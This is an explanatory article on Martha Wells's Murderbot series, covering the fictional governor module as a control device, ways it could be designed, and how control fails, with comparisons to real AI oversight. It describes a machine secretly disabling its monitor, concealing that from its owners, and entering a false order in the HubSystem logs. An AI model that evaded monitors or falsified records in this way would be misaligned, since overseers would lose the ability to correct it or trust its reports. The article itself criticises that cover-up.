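# Rogue security robots and governor modules in science fiction, and their effect on public views of AI control

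## The Murderbot Diaries and the question of AI control

The Murderbot Diaries is a science fiction series by the American author Martha Wells, narrated by a security machine that has secretly freed itself from its owner's control. The narrator, which calls itself Murderbot but never aloud, is a SecUnit, a security construct that a company owns and rents out to guard clients. It has a governor module, an implanted device that monitors a construct and punishes or kills it for disobedience. *All Systems Red* (Wells, 2017), the first book, begins when the module no longer controls the narrator. "I could have become a mass murderer after I hacked my governor module," it says, but it then discovered that it could reach the entertainment channels on the company's satellites. It has spent nearly all of the more than 35,000 hours since then, about four years, on serials, films, books, plays and music,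 and it concludes, "As a heartless killing machine, I was a terrible failure."

The joke works because readers expect a machine that breaks its restraint to turn on people, and this one catches up on a soap opera. It also separates loss of control from disaster, which the familiar plot treats as a single event. The company can no longer punish its SecUnit or compel it to obey, but Murderbot still does its job. A few paragraphs into the first chapter, it drags a scientist out of the mouth of a burrowing animal and shoves itself in instead. Murderbot is still rogue, if the word means a machine that acts outside its controllers' authority, whatever the cause. The company does not know this, and Murderbot keeps it secret because, if it were discovered, its organic parts would be destroyed and the rest scrapped.

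### The setting

Corporations run most of the space in Wells's books, known as the Corporation Rim, and compete to exploit its planets and indentured workers. A team that wants to survey a new planet needs a company's approval and has to take the company's supplies, including SecUnits. The stated reason is the team's safety, but contracts go to the lowest bidder and the product is shoddy. Murderbot grumbles that its education modules cover little except murdering, and that even those are the cheap versions. Clients have limited say. Dr. Mensah, who leads the survey team in the first book, protested about ten times before she accepted delivery.

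Mensah's team comes from Preservation, an independent and more egalitarian world outside the Rim. Wells does not consider the Rim a dystopia or Preservation a utopia. In the Scientific American interview *We’re Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*, she says that people in the Rim mostly get by, and that people on Preservation still have prejudices, though they are working on them. Murderbot is equipment under contract in the Rim, which the books treat as a kind of slavery, but on Preservation it could live legally without the company.

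The series has several kinds of thinking being. Humans are much as they are now, except that most who can afford it connect to "the feed", a data network that carries everything from emergency alarms to soap operas. Augmented humans were born human and later took implants. Bots are fully mechanical and vary enormously in intelligence. Some haul cargo, while one, which Murderbot names ART, runs a research ship and is cleverer than almost anyone else in the books. Constructs combine machine parts with cloned human tissue, and companies manufacture them for particular work. SecUnits guard, CombatUnits fight and ComfortUnits provide sex. A construct can look so much like an augmented human that Murderbot passes for one after ART makes some changes to its body. The two differ in origin, which in the Rim determines who is a person and who is property.

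The first chapter gives a practical reason for building guards with human tissue. After the animal attacks, the team's automated medical system concentrates on the scientist who is bleeding. It does not check the vital signs of her colleague Dr. Volescu and assumes that he can leave on his own, although he is in shock and cannot. Murderbot opens its helmet so that he can see a face, then talks to him all the way up the side of the crater. It later explains to Mensah that part of its job is to disregard the automated systems when they make mistakes, and adds in its narration that this is why clients need constructs. The company installs a governor module so that the guard cannot use the same judgement to overrule the company.

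Alexander Skarsgård, who plays Murderbot on television, gave a different account of the organic parts in WBUR's *Alexander Skarsgård stars in Apple TV+ series 'Murderbot'* (2025). He said they make SecUnits easier for clients to relate to and give each unit distinctive features, so that hunters can find one that goes rogue. Wells told Scientific American that Murderbot suffers from anxiety and depression because it relies on human neural tissue, and that ART, which has none, does not. ART is therefore a closer match for AI than the partly human Murderbot, at least in what it is made of.

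### Publication and television

Tor published the first book in May 2017 and the eighth in May 2026.

| Book | Published | Story |
|---|---|---|
| *All Systems Red* | May 2017 | Murderbot guards a survey team that someone is trying to kill |
| *Artificial Condition* | May 2018 | It returns to a mining site to investigate killings that it barely remembers |
| *Rogue Protocol* | August 2018 | It looks for evidence against the corporation GrayCris on an abandoned terraforming station |
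| *Exit Strategy* | October 2018 | It rescues Mensah from GrayCris |
| *Network Effect* | May 2020 | It and ART search for ART's missing crew near a contaminated colony |
| *Fugitive Telemetry* | April 2021 | It investigates a murder on Preservation's station, before the events of *Network Effect* |
| *System Collapse* | November 2023 | It tries to keep a corporation from seizing a colony and its people |
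| *Platform Decay* | May 2026 | It brings members of Mensah's family out of a station that circles a planet |

The first four books are novellas that form one continuous story, and *Network Effect* was the first novel. Wells has also written short stories about the same characters. The list on her website, *The Murderbot Diaries*, dates "Compulsory" to the January 2019 issue of *Wired* and "Home: Habitat, Range, Niche, Territory" to May 2020. A third story, "Rapport", appeared in *Reactor* magazine in July 2025, according to her news page. Wells told the podcast host Sarah Wendell that in the newest book she wanted to show Murderbot recovering from what it went through in the two novels that come before it in story order.

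Few recent science fiction series have done better at awards than *The Murderbot Diaries*. SF Encyclopedia's *Wells, Martha* lists a Hugo, a Nebula and a Locus Award for *All Systems Red*, the same three for *Network Effect*, and another Hugo in 2021 for the series. Wells withdrew *Fugitive Telemetry* from the Nebula finalists, but it won a Locus Award. According to the publisher's description in NetGalley's *Platform Decay*, that book reached the *New York Times* and *USA Today* bestseller lists.

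The television adaptation brought the story to people who had not read the books. Apple scheduled the premiere of *Murderbot* for 16 May 2025 on Apple TV+, now called Apple TV (Apple, 2025). Chris and Paul Weitz created the show, with Wells as consulting producer, and adapted the first novella into ten episodes. Apple renewed it on 10 July 2025, a day before the finale.

The second season has not yet appeared. Apple announced on 21 August 2026 that production was under way (Walton, 2026, *AppleTV Sci-fi Hit Announces Production on Season 2*). In November, Steve Buscemi, who has joined the cast, said that filming was finished and that he thought the show would return in the summer of 2027. Krajewski (2026), in *Hitowy serial science fiction od Apple TV z terminem premiery drugiego sezonu*, reported this and added that Apple had still not given an official date. The new season will draw on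 the second, third and fourth books.

A reviewer for the magazine Strange Horizons observed that the novella keeps the reader inside Murderbot's head, while the show lets the viewer watch other people react to it. The show also spells out what the novella mentions only in a few bitter asides. For example, technicians complain about constant glitches while they assemble heavily armed SecUnits, and characters discuss the terms of indenture contracts as if they were ordinary. Someone who knows only the show has therefore seen more of the companies but heard less of Murderbot's narration. Anyone making a claim about what "Murderbot" teaches its audience ought to specify whether that audience read the book or watched the show.

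### AI oversight and public intuition

AI oversight is the means by which people limit, monitor, correct or stop a real AI system. "AI control" often means the same thing, although some safety researchers use it only for measures that should work even if a model tries to evade them.

Suppose a firm lets an AI model work on its software as an agent, a program that takes actions instead of only answering questions. The firm can limit the agent by giving it an account that can read certain files but cannot delete them. It can monitor the agent by recording every command and having a person or a second model read the record. If the agent does something unwanted, the firm can give it new instructions, and the model's developer can retrain it. The firm can also stop the agent by ending the process or withdrawing the account. Outside testers and regulators check the firm and the developer. These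 controls are mostly permissions, records, and people who review them, and very little of this resembles a device in the machine's body. They can fail for ordinary reasons, such as an account with too many permissions or a record that nobody read.

Most people never see any of these arrangements, but they have opinions about AI anyway. A public intuition is a quick judgement formed without technical knowledge. A stranger asked whether an advanced AI would resist a shutdown will usually answer within seconds, with no idea where the model runs or who could end the process. The answer may well be right, but it is still an intuition because of how the person reached it. It could be based on almost anything, such as an hour with a chatbot, a headline, a conversation with a relative, or a film.

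When WBUR asked Skarsgård whether the show had made him think about artificial intelligence, he described swinging between inspiration and terror, and worried about an arms race without successful regulation. He said a real machine that gained free will might not be as pleasant as Murderbot, which watches its soap opera and causes no trouble: "I don't think we should really bet on that outcome." This is sensible advice, but it keeps the show's premise that the danger begins when a machine acquires free will. An agent without free will can still delete the wrong files because someone gave it too much access. One actor promoting a series is not evidence about the public, and the interviewer had invited the comparison, but his answer illustrates how a story might influence someone who thinks he is disagreeing with it.

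### Accuracy and influence

It is easy to confuse whether such stories describe control accurately with whether they change what people believe. Their accuracy depends on whether real AI systems have anything like a governor module and whether real safeguards fail the way fictional ones do.

Judging the accuracy of a fictional device requires comparing it with real systems and the record of how they have behaved, while judging its influence requires studying readers and viewers. Scientific American reported that *Murderbot* was consistently among its streamer's most-watched series, which means that many people saw it, but viewing figures don't establish whether it changed their opinions.

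A story's accuracy also doesn't determine whether it persuades. One viewer might finish the first season convinced that real AI models contain a chip that hurts them when they disobey, in which case the story was inaccurate but persuasive. Another might enjoy the same ten episodes, never connect them with the chatbot on her phone, and keep her earlier beliefs, so the same inaccuracy would have no effect. A third might come to suspect that a company which rents out machines on the cheapest terms will skimp on checking them. That belief might be sound even though the company is invented, and the story would then be both accurate on this point and persuasive.

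The third viewer's case shows that a story can be accurate in some parts and inaccurate in others. *All Systems Red* describes a device, an owner with commercial motives, clients who did not want the product, and a monitoring system that has failed for four years to detect that its subject is free. The device could be pure fantasy while the negligence around it is realistic, and a reader might absorb either part or neither.

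Speaking to Scientific American, Wells wondered whether decades of fictional machine minds have "sort of convinced people" that real ones now exist. Her guess is about what people think AI is. Fiction could change that belief a great deal without changing whether people think anyone can control AI.

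## How the governor module controls a SecUnit

Murderbot mentions the governor module's rules in passing, usually while breaking one, so readers have to piece the device together from remarks scattered across Wells's series. These remarks describe a fairly specific machine, though some parts are missing and a few don't fit with the rest.

Only constructs have governor modules, not humans, augmented humans or bots. Bots do not need one because their programming already controls them. In *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, Slocombe and Dennis (2021) attribute this difference between constructs and bots to a construct's human tissue, which makes its behaviour harder to predict. Murderbot dismisses one of its own urges as the kind that "comes from my organic parts that the governor is supposed to squash."

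### What the module detects

*Surviving the Corporate Galaxy* (Rivera, 2020), an interview with Wells for the Brookfield Institute, a Canadian research group, describes the module as something that "observes and controls" a SecUnit's actions. Much of the observing happens outside the SecUnit. The survey team's habitat in *All Systems Red* runs on HubSystem, an automated system that keeps logs and issues commands, and one of its command feeds controls the module. Murderbot worries that HubSystem will log the extra activity if it listens to music on duty. When Murderbot yells at Dr. Ratthi, one of the surveyors, it explains that HubSystem could log the disrespect and trigger punishment through the module. Since HubSystem keeps the record and the module inflicts the pain, an offence that HubSystem doesn't log presumably goes unpunished.

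The module can make some inferences without HubSystem. It tracks how far the SecUnit is from its clients, and in *Network Effect* Murderbot considers how to cheat the distance limit. Murderbot explains that dead clients don't count, because otherwise a SecUnit could kill one and carry the body around. It then concedes that this would never work, because even the module, though much cruder than a HubSystem, could have detected the trick. Slocombe and Dennis conclude that the module must have some awareness of context and does more than punish a list of banned acts.

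The company also uses SecUnits to watch the customers who pay to hire them. The catalogue entry *The Murderbot Diaries (murderbots record everything)* reproduces a passage in which Murderbot admits that it records all its clients' conversations, and that the company searches the recordings for anything it can sell. Everyone knows the company does this, but nobody can stop it.

### What the module forbids

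Wells told Rivera that SecUnits cannot go more than 100 metres from the clients who rent them. Murderbot says it had to stay within a hundred metres of at least one client at all times, or the governor module "would fry me." Taken literally, this means the module would also punish a SecUnit whose clients flew off without it. Other restrictions appear in similar asides.

| Restriction | What lifts it | Consequence of a breach |
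|---|---|---|
| Stay within 100 metres of at least one client | No known exception | The module would "fry" the SecUnit |
| Speak respectfully to clients | No known exception | HubSystem could log the offence and trigger punishment |
| Do not ride in the cabin with humans | A client's spoken permission | Unclear |
| Do not hack feeds or other systems | A specific order | The module blocks the attempt or punishes it |
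| Obey orders | Commands with higher priority | Punishment, up to death |

The ban on hacking is odd because the company built a very capable hacker. In the opening chapter of *Artificial Condition* (Wells, 2018), Murderbot explains that its designers meant it to work almost as a component of the company's own security systems. It gets past a station's identity checks and weapons scanners without much trouble. It also mentions that it got access to the feeds only after hacking the module. The company wanted a guard that understood how security systems work, but had to stop it from using that knowledge for its own purposes.

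A rule that keeps governed SecUnits from misusing their skills also keeps them from finding a rogue, as Wells shows in a scene from *System Collapse*. In the chapter that Tor released as *Murderbot Returns! Read the First Chapter of System Collapse by Martha Wells* (2023), Murderbot is posing as an injured human a few metres from a rival corporation's SecUnit, which could expose it. But a SecUnit with a working module may detect and hack systems only on a specific order. Murderbot's disguise survives partly because the corporation, like most employers, is too paranoid about its own SecUnits to give that order.

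The restrictions in the table concern the client's authority and the company's property, and none of them forbids killing. Violence seems to fall under the same principle. In the opening of *Network Effect*, excerpted by the publisher Macmillan, Murderbot faces armed raiders, some without helmets. It mentions a trick with small drones that a SecUnit can use only on a client's order, or once its module has stopped working. The module checks whether someone has authorised the act, so it is a safety device only by the company's definition of safety. Slocombe and Dennis note that GrayCris, the villainous corporation of the early books, uses constructs to commit murder for profit. They infer that the module enforces whatever standards one party imposes on another, which need not be ethical.

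### Pain and orders

Murderbot compares the module's punishment to "being shot by a high-grade energy weapon, only from the inside out." The novelist K. Eason quotes this line in *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* (2023), an essay on labour in the series, and observes that corporations control SecUnits by force rather than economics. Corporations can hold a human worker through an indenture contract, but a SecUnit has no wages to lose or debt to pay off, so they use pain. Wells told Rivera that the module can also kill a SecUnit for disobeying orders.

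Several parties can give those orders, sometimes at once. During the animal attack that opens *All Systems Red*, conflicting commands fill Murderbot's feed. HubSystem requests data while also trying to supply some, Dr. Mensah transmits readings from her aircraft, and the module sends a burst of commands, which Murderbot ignores. Mensah then uses her priority as survey leader to mute everything except the medical system and the aircraft. Murderbot says the emergency feed would have come first even for a SecUnit with a working module. Commands are therefore ranked, although Wells never gives the full ranking.

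The short story "Compulsory" has the clearest example of an order that a SecUnit ought not to follow. A mine worker named Sekai has fallen down a shaft, and HubSystem orders Murderbot to hold its position because a safety bot is on the way. The mine's owners have saved money on safety bots, so the nearest one is 200 metres up and will arrive too late to save her. Murderbot goes down after her. It then alters HubSystem to register an order to save her, which hides the fact that its governor module no longer works. An obedient SecUnit would have let her die. Nobody in the story wanted that outcome, but a working governor module would have enforced the order to wait by punishing disobedience.

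An override is a command or device that lets someone else directly control a machine's actions. In *All Systems Red*, Murderbot says that a "combat override module" turns a mostly autonomous construct into a "gun puppet". The ordinary governor module gives less control, leaving the construct to think and move for itself. *The Diary of the Artifically Inteligent Android* (Križková, 2024), a thesis on the series, describes SecUnits as semi-autonomous, meaning that they make plans and take actions within guidelines that their human handlers have set.

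### Slocombe and Dennis's classification

It is harder to establish how much of that thinking the module reaches. Slocombe and Dennis ask how anyone could build such a device, and they separate three choices a designer would have to make. Suppose a SecUnit has to get through a locked door. It could ask a client for the code, hack the lock or break the frame, but its owner does not want it to hack anything.

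A governor module could be permissive or prohibitive. A permissive module allows only the actions on its list, so it blocks good ideas that nobody listed. If the list includes asking for the door code but not knocking, the SecUnit can ask but cannot knock. A prohibitive module lists only what the SecUnit may not do, roughly as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics do, so it allows harms that nobody listed. It would rule out hacking the door but allow knocking, waiting and breaking the frame. Slocombe and Dennis add that a permissive module would need to model every state of mind that could lead to action, much as a grammar covers every possible sentence without listing them all. That could be enormously complex.

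The designer must also decide where to put the module. It can sit in front of the SecUnit's decision-making and let through only acceptable options. This takes a lot of processing before the SecUnit starts to compare its options. It also makes the module part of how the SecUnit thinks, so removing it would stop the thinking as well. Alternatively, the module can sit beside the decision-making and approve or reject each proposal. This design is simpler and needs less processing, but it is easier to attack because the SecUnit can still think normally without the module. Most real research on such devices, including Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for military robots, puts the check beside the system that makes the choices.

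The remaining choice concerns timing. An artificial mind conceives of an action, in Slocombe and Dennis's terms, when the action is a possible solution to a problem. It desires the action when that is the preferred solution, and performs it when it carries it out. A module could intervene at any of these stages:

- If it acts on conception, hacking the lock never occurs to the SecUnit.
- If it acts on desire, the SecUnit thinks of hacking the lock but does not prefer it. The module might make the wish impossible, or it might only rank hacking so low that the SecUnit would choose it in an emergency.
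- If it acts on performance, the SecUnit can want to hack the lock and still be unable to do it.

Most of the evidence in the books fits a module that prohibits certain actions but is separate from the SecUnit's thinking. Governed constructs do things that nobody ordered, such as when four ComfortUnits died trying to stop the killings at the Ganaka Pit mine. The rival SecUnit in *System Collapse* also has some latitude. It shoots a berserk farm machine that is about to land on Murderbot, but it fires late and does nothing to shield Murderbot, which appears to be human, from the wreckage. Murderbot is furious because a SecUnit could have done better, and no supervisor would have had time to countermand the rescue. Its complaint makes sense only if a governed SecUnit can do its job well or badly.

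### The ComfortUnit's request

The best test of the classification is a conversation in *Artificial Condition* between Murderbot and a ComfortUnit, or sex construct, owned by a human called Tlacey. ART, the research ship's intelligence, tells Murderbot that the ComfortUnit's governor module is engaged, so the ComfortUnit is not rogue and is probably telling the truth.

The ComfortUnit proposes that they kill all the humans. Murderbot finds this a strange solution and thinks it sounds like something a human would say, so it suspects the words came from Tlacey. But it also senses real feeling underneath, which it does not think is directed at humans in general. It asks whether Tlacey knows the ComfortUnit wants to kill her. "She knows," the ComfortUnit replies, then sends a package of malware, which Murderbot does not open. Murderbot later analyses the contents and finds the line "Please help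 me."

Slocombe and Dennis draw most of their conclusions about the module from this exchange. The ComfortUnit can think of killing its owner, Tlacey, and want to do it, so the module does not act at either stage. The module blocks the killing but not a request for help to a heavily armed stranger, even though that help might well involve harming or killing Tlacey. Slocombe and Dennis find this odd, and it is if the module's purpose is to keep owners alive.

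The hidden message offers a possible explanation. Tlacey probably ordered the ComfortUnit to send the malware, in which case it was obeying her when it sent the plea. A module that compares actions with orders would have found a match. To catch the message, the module would have had to read the package, understand the sentence and predict what Murderbot might do about it. Slocombe and Dennis point out that even a simple ban on killing requires a machine to recognise humans, know what can kill them and foresee the results of its own acts. Foreseeing how somebody else will respond to a request is harder still. A module that blocked every remark that might end in harm would leave a construct almost unable to speak.

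Slocombe and Dennis see a similar gap in the film *Ex Machina* (2014), where an android, Ava, whispers something to another android, Kyoko, and their maker, Nathan, later dies on Kyoko's knife. Critics usually write that Kyoko stabs him. Slocombe and Dennis suggest that Ava may only have told her to stand in a corridor and hold up a knife, and that Nathan then stepped back onto it. On that reading, Kyoko followed a harmless instruction, and a ban on killing would not have stopped her.

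This type of control also doesn't change what the construct wants. The ComfortUnit hates Tlacey as much with the module engaged as it would without it, and probably more, since the module helps keep it with her. Tlacey knows that her safety depends entirely on the module and carries on regardless. Slocombe and Dennis note that people in the series are confident in their modules even when they expect a construct to want its owner dead. If the module stops working, the owner is alone with a construct that has had years to develop a grievance. An owner who had treated the construct decently, or had found some way to change what it wanted, would still have some protection.

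Rivera writes that Murderbot gained free will by hacking its module, and Murderbot uses the same words about itself in "Compulsory". Križková argues that whether this is true depends on the definition of free will. Murderbot acquired it with the hack if free will means acting on one's wishes, but had it from the start if it means being able to recognise one's own desires, even when fear of death prevents acting on them. The ComfortUnit is good evidence for the second definition, because it plainly knows what it wants while its module is working.

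### Prevention and punishment

Slocombe and Dennis are not sure whether the ComfortUnit is unable to kill Tlacey or unwilling to face the consequences. These are different kinds of control, because prevention works whatever the construct feels about the act, while punishment comes afterward and deters the construct only if it expects the pain and wants to avoid it.

Wells describes governor modules as both punishing and preventing forbidden acts. The rule about respectful speech works by punishment. When Ratthi jumps up to fetch some equipment cases during the animal attack, Murderbot yells "No!" at him, and moments later the animal comes up underneath the ramp. A SecUnit with a working module could have shouted the same warning, and Ratthi would have heard it, but HubSystem might then have logged it as disrespect and hurt the SecUnit. Wells is less consistent about hacking. In *Exit Strategy*,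 Murderbot says that governor modules "wouldn't let" other SecUnits hack systems or look for Murderbot's hacks without human direction, which sounds like prevention. Later in the same book, it says that they could try, but their modules would punish them.

The two remarks may be compatible. People often say that an employer won't let them do something when they mean that they would lose their job. If the pain is certain and comes fast enough, a SecUnit might never finish a forbidden hack, and to an observer it would look as if the module had blocked the action directly. The difference would still matter a great deal to an owner, because punishment doesn't deter a construct that is willing to suffer or die, and such a construct could complete one forbidden act. Punishment also works only on a subject that can feel pain and dread it, so a company that relies on it has to keep its equipment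 capable of suffering.

Deterrence and prevention can overlap. The lethal penalty for straying deters a SecUnit from crossing the 100-metre line and stops one that has crossed it from going any further. Applying the penalty also destroys an expensive machine and leaves the clients without a guard.

### What Wells leaves unclear

Some of the details do not fit a single design. Murderbot says in "Compulsory" that for its entire existence someone controlled 93 percent of its behaviour. That seems too much control for a short list of prohibitions, and more consistent with a permissive module or a steady stream of orders. If the module squashes impulses, as Murderbot says in *All Systems Red*, it may sometimes suppress desires as well as actions, but the ComfortUnit's desires are intact. ART's remark about truthfulness is also a problem, because an engaged module might make a construct answer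 honestly, but the owner could presumably order it to lie, and the module would then enforce the lie.

Some of this vagueness arises because Murderbot narrates the whole story, and Slocombe and Dennis do not consider it a reliable judge of its own mind. After it jumps into the mine shaft to save Sekai, it says it is not entirely sure why it sometimes does things. It may also be unsure which of its old habits came from the module and which from training, fear or its own temperament. Wells also had no need to settle the matter, because she was writing about a character who resents the device, and engineering details would have slowed the story.

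Slocombe and Dennis state that they are not judging the accuracy of Wells's device or recommending it as a model for engineers. They use the gaps in her account to identify decisions that a real designer would have to make, such as which acts to forbid, whether a machine should be aware of the part that restrains it, and whether it should be able to reinterpret its own governing code or release other machines from theirs. The company in Wells's fiction seems to have overlooked the possibility that a SecUnit would interfere with its own module. Murderbot found the specifications for the company's systems in an ordinary download and used them to work out the module's codes, and the module did not forbid its own removal.

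## How control fails in the Murderbot stories

In the fourth episode of the television series, unfamiliar SecUnits attack Murderbot at the habitat of DeltFall, another survey team on the same planet. *Who is controlling the rogue SecUnits in Murderbot?*, a recap on the entertainment site Winter Is Coming, calls the attackers rogue and asks who controls them. The question makes sense only because people use "rogue" for several different failures. If a machine has freed itself, nobody controls it. If an outsider has captured it, someone other than its rightful controller does. If its owner has ordered it to do harm, the controls are working. The people under attack would find it hard to tell these cases apart, but a SecUnit that kills on its owner's orders isn't strictly rogue, because it is acting within its controller's authority.

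### Ganaka Pit

Murderbot took its name from a massacre it barely remembers. Roughly 35,000 hours before *Artificial Condition*, while under contract at a mine called Ganaka Pit, it lost control of its systems and killed its clients. Fifty-seven people died. When it tells ART, it can think of only two explanations. Either a malfunction made it kill and it hacked its governor module afterwards, or it hacked the module so that it could kill.

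ART finds this illogical. It asks whether the killings happened, whether somebody used Murderbot to cause them, and who benefited. It also asks why, if a hacked module was to blame, the company never checked the replacement and noticed that Murderbot had hacked it too.

Wells has Murderbot find the answer in security recordings at the abandoned mine, where ten SecUnit cubicles stand empty. A rival mine wanted to get its own shipment to the cargo transport first, so it created malware to shut down Ganaka Pit's hauler bots temporarily. It sent the malware in an update to Ganaka Pit's ComfortUnits, intending it to spread from them to the haulers, but the malware used the ComfortUnits' feeds to reach SecSystem, which ran the mine's security. Two technicians noticed and discussed something strange but did not stop the malware. SecSystem then infected the SecUnits, bots and drones, until everything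 on the site that could move by itself "had lost its mind." The SecUnits killed the people they were guarding and attacked each other, while the bots smashed into anything that moved. The four ComfortUnits, which the malware had not affected, decided that their best option was to reset SecSystem by hand, and they died in the attempt.

"Capture" slightly overstates what happened, because the saboteurs took control of the SecUnits away from the mine without gaining it themselves, and nobody wanted a massacre. Slocombe and Dennis also point out that Murderbot went rogue before it hacked its module, so the module was in place during the killings and did not prevent them. The module punishes a SecUnit for bad choices, so it can do little when the SecUnit isn't choosing its actions. SecSystem was the mine's more serious weakness, because anything that infected it could use it to reach every machine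 on the site.

The company retrieved Murderbot, purged its memory and installed a new governor module. A purge can't wipe organic neural tissue, so Murderbot still knew that it had killed people but not why. It survived because SecUnits are "too expensive to destroy," according to course notes on the novella from UNC Charlotte. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, the official records disappeared and the killings became a horror story among local miners. The recordings that explained the massacre were still in the control centre four years later, and apparently nobody had wanted to look at them.

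### How Murderbot freed itself

Murderbot disabled the new module "so that it wouldn't happen again", a reason its owner would probably never have guessed. Slocombe and Dennis can't tell why the module didn't prevent this. It may have detected no intent to cause harm, or it may not have detected that these steps would switch it off.

Murderbot could only guess that hacking its governor module would help prevent another massacre. It did not yet know about the malware, and for all it knew, a SecUnit was more dangerous without a module than with one. The hack did, however, close off one way for outsiders to control it. At the end of the first chapter of *All Systems Red*, Murderbot is in its repair cubicle, reviewing recordings of the animal attack, when it finds an "abort" order in the HubSystem command feed, which "currently believed it controlled" its governor module. Murderbot assumes that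 the order is a glitch.

Mensah's team later confirms that someone has hacked HubSystem, which makes sabotage a much better explanation for the order. The order would probably have made a governed SecUnit break off the rescue and leave Dr. Bharadwaj, the scientist in the animal's mouth, to die. Murderbot didn't notice it at the time. Bharadwaj survived partly because nobody, including the people trying to kill her, could control Murderbot by then.

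### The combat override module

Disabling its governor module did not protect Murderbot from attackers who could reach its body. Mensah's team loses contact with DeltFall, goes to investigate and finds everyone there dead. Hostile SecUnits overpower Murderbot, strip off much of its armour and attach a combat override module to its neck. The module begins loading instructions that will turn Murderbot into a "gun puppet". Reactor's *The Martha Wells Book Club* (2025), a critic's reread of the novella, observes that Wells focuses less on the battle than on Murderbot's rage at what the attackers are doing to its body.

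Murderbot has very little time before the override takes effect. "You have to kill me," it tells the humans, and when they hesitate, it grabs the weapon and shoots itself. Strange Horizons contrasts this with the television version, in which the crew members all refuse and Murderbot shoots itself anyway. In both versions the team removes the override and repairs Murderbot.

At Ganaka Pit the attackers had unleashed machines that nobody could direct, but here they would have controlled Murderbot and used it to kill Mensah's team. No safeguard in Murderbot's design prevented this. The team's safety depended on Murderbot noticing what was happening, deciding that it would rather die, and still being able to use its arm, which is a poor basis for a safety system.

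The attackers in the television series also have a cover story. According to Theme Ontology, an online catalogue of story themes, the hostile SecUnit tried to make Murderbot look like the culprit. This might well have worked, because everyone in the Corporation Rim has heard of rogue SecUnits. An investigator who found a dead survey team and a SecUnit with a disabled module would have had no obvious reason to keep looking.

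### GrayCris

GrayCris, a rival corporation with its own survey team on the planet, is behind the attack. In Theme Ontology's *Foreign Object*, a synopsis of a later episode, Mensah's team works out that GrayCris is illegally seeking alien remnants and plans to kill the team once it learns where the remnants are. GrayCris has already used SecUnits to wipe out DeltFall, and it then leaves Mensah's team an invitation to a meeting. In the show, according to TV Obsessive's *Murderbot S1E8 Recap* (2025), a woman who seems to be the GrayCris leader says there has been a misunderstanding, but nobody believes her.

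GrayCris's own SecUnits are killing people because their controllers want those people dead, not because the units have malfunctioned or been stolen. A more reliable governor module would only make them carry out those orders more reliably. Murderbot understands this about SecUnits, and in a passage from *Fugitive Telemetry* quoted by Fantastika Journal, it calls itself "a killing machine for whichever humans rented me". It says that some of its ordinary clients tortured it for amusement, and that others would have told it to put the bleeding Bharadwaj down and go back for the equipment, an order that a properly working SecUnit would have obeyed.

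GrayCris gets caught because there are survivors and recordings. At the start of *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot skims a news report in which the company, DeltFall, Preservation and three other political entities are all pursuing GrayCris, while some of them fight each other over jurisdiction and who will pay. The report includes Murderbot's own footage of the bodies at DeltFall.

A company worried about SecUnits freeing themselves could keep their specifications out of routine downloads and inspect their governor modules now and then. Those measures would not have helped at Ganaka Pit, which needed someone to check updates and a security system that could not infect every machine at once. Technical measures are nearly useless against GrayCris as long as GrayCris controls them, so restraining it takes someone outside the corporation with the power to punish it.

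### What Murderbot does with its freedom

Murderbot's first concern is to avoid discovery, so it behaves like an obedient SecUnit even when it has no need to. After the animal attack, it is holding Bharadwaj's torn suit closed and has to bring her into the aircraft's cabin. Nothing could stop it from walking in, but it tells Mensah that it can't let go of the suit and waits for her to invite it aboard. Caution also partly explains why it prefers serials to news, which travels closer to protected data and is more likely to trigger an alarm when downloaded.

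Murderbot becomes bolder after it leaves Mensah's team. On its way to ART's ship, it hacks an identity check and some weapon-scanning drones, then deletes a guard bot's memory of meeting it. It could also hack a transport into carrying it, but it finds the idea creepy and offers hundreds of hours of media in exchange for a ride. Once aboard the empty ship, it patrols, even though it has no clients to guard and no governor module to punish it for sitting down. It recognises patrolling as a habit it will have to get over, so some of its apparent obedience evidently didn't depend on the module.

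Murderbot disobeys most deliberately in "Compulsory". After another miner bumps Sekai off a platform, Murderbot ignores HubSystem's order to wait and goes down the mine shaft after her. According to Murderbot Wiki's *Compulsory*, a fan synopsis, Murderbot is there to prevent theft, violence against management, and fights between workers that would reduce productivity, so saving her isn't its job. Subterranean Press' *Compulsory*, the publisher's description of a longer version, presents the choice as staying still under orders or pausing a very exciting episode and risking discovery.

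Murderbot pauses its serial, and Sekai, who had earlier said that SecUnits creeped her out, thanks it for saving her. It then goes back to the episode, hoping someone will save the character in danger there too.

It is hard to object to the rescue, but the false order that Murderbot enters in HubSystem to cover it up causes problems that the story doesn't address. Anyone who reviews the incident will conclude that HubSystem ordered a rescue and a SecUnit carried it out. The mine's managers won't learn that their system would have let a worker die, that their safety bots are too far apart, or that they have lost control of a heavily armed machine. The next person who falls may not have Murderbot nearby. Because the company's policy is to destroy every rogue, a harmless one has the same reason to falsify records as a dangerous one.

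### Why the Preservation team trusts it

Murderbot's secret comes out because the team saves its life. While it is unconscious after DeltFall, Gurathin connects to its systems and finds that it disabled its governor module long before they hired it. Gurathin, an augmented human whom the company once exploited, has been suspicious from the start. In the television version, described in Starry Mag's *Murderbot*, Murderbot wakes to find that the team has repaired and immobilised it, and Gurathin argues that it "was already rogue" before the attack.

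He is right, but the discovery also changes what the team knows about Murderbot's actions so far. They had assumed the module required it to rescue Bharadwaj and Volescu from the animal, and now they know it chose to. It could also have killed the team in their sleep on any night of the survey. In Theme Ontology's *Rogue War Tracker Infinite*, Mensah says she still trusts it because it acted to protect the team. In the same synopsis, Murderbot complains about how naive the scientists are.

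Murderbot has a point. A SecUnit in hiding has to do its job, so weeks of good service are weaker evidence than they seem. The rescues are somewhat stronger evidence, because Murderbot put more effort into them than its cover required. Shooting itself was a real sacrifice, but the team can't be sure why it did so. Theme Ontology explains that it wanted to avoid killing the researchers, but a machine that cared nothing for them might also prefer death to being controlled by someone else.

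Then the team learns about Ganaka Pit. In the show this happens during surgery on Gurathin's leg, when Murderbot plugs into his data port to block the pain and he sees its name and the 57 deaths. He tells the others. Murderbot says it doesn't know whether it killed those people, agrees that it may be defective and dangerous, and walks out. Viewers hear it consider abandoning or betraying the team, but the humans don't know about this when it comes back with a plan.

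The humans also need Murderbot. Reactor's critic writes that they eventually realise they have to trust it, since nobody else can get them off the planet alive. Jeremy Brett's *Review of Murderbot* (2026) instead emphasises their principles. It describes a team that comes to value Murderbot's autonomy and will risk their own lives for it, though Brett discloses that he is a friend of Wells and the archivist of her papers. The two readings are compatible, because people with no alternative can still sincerely trust someone, but they are not in a good position to weigh the evidence.

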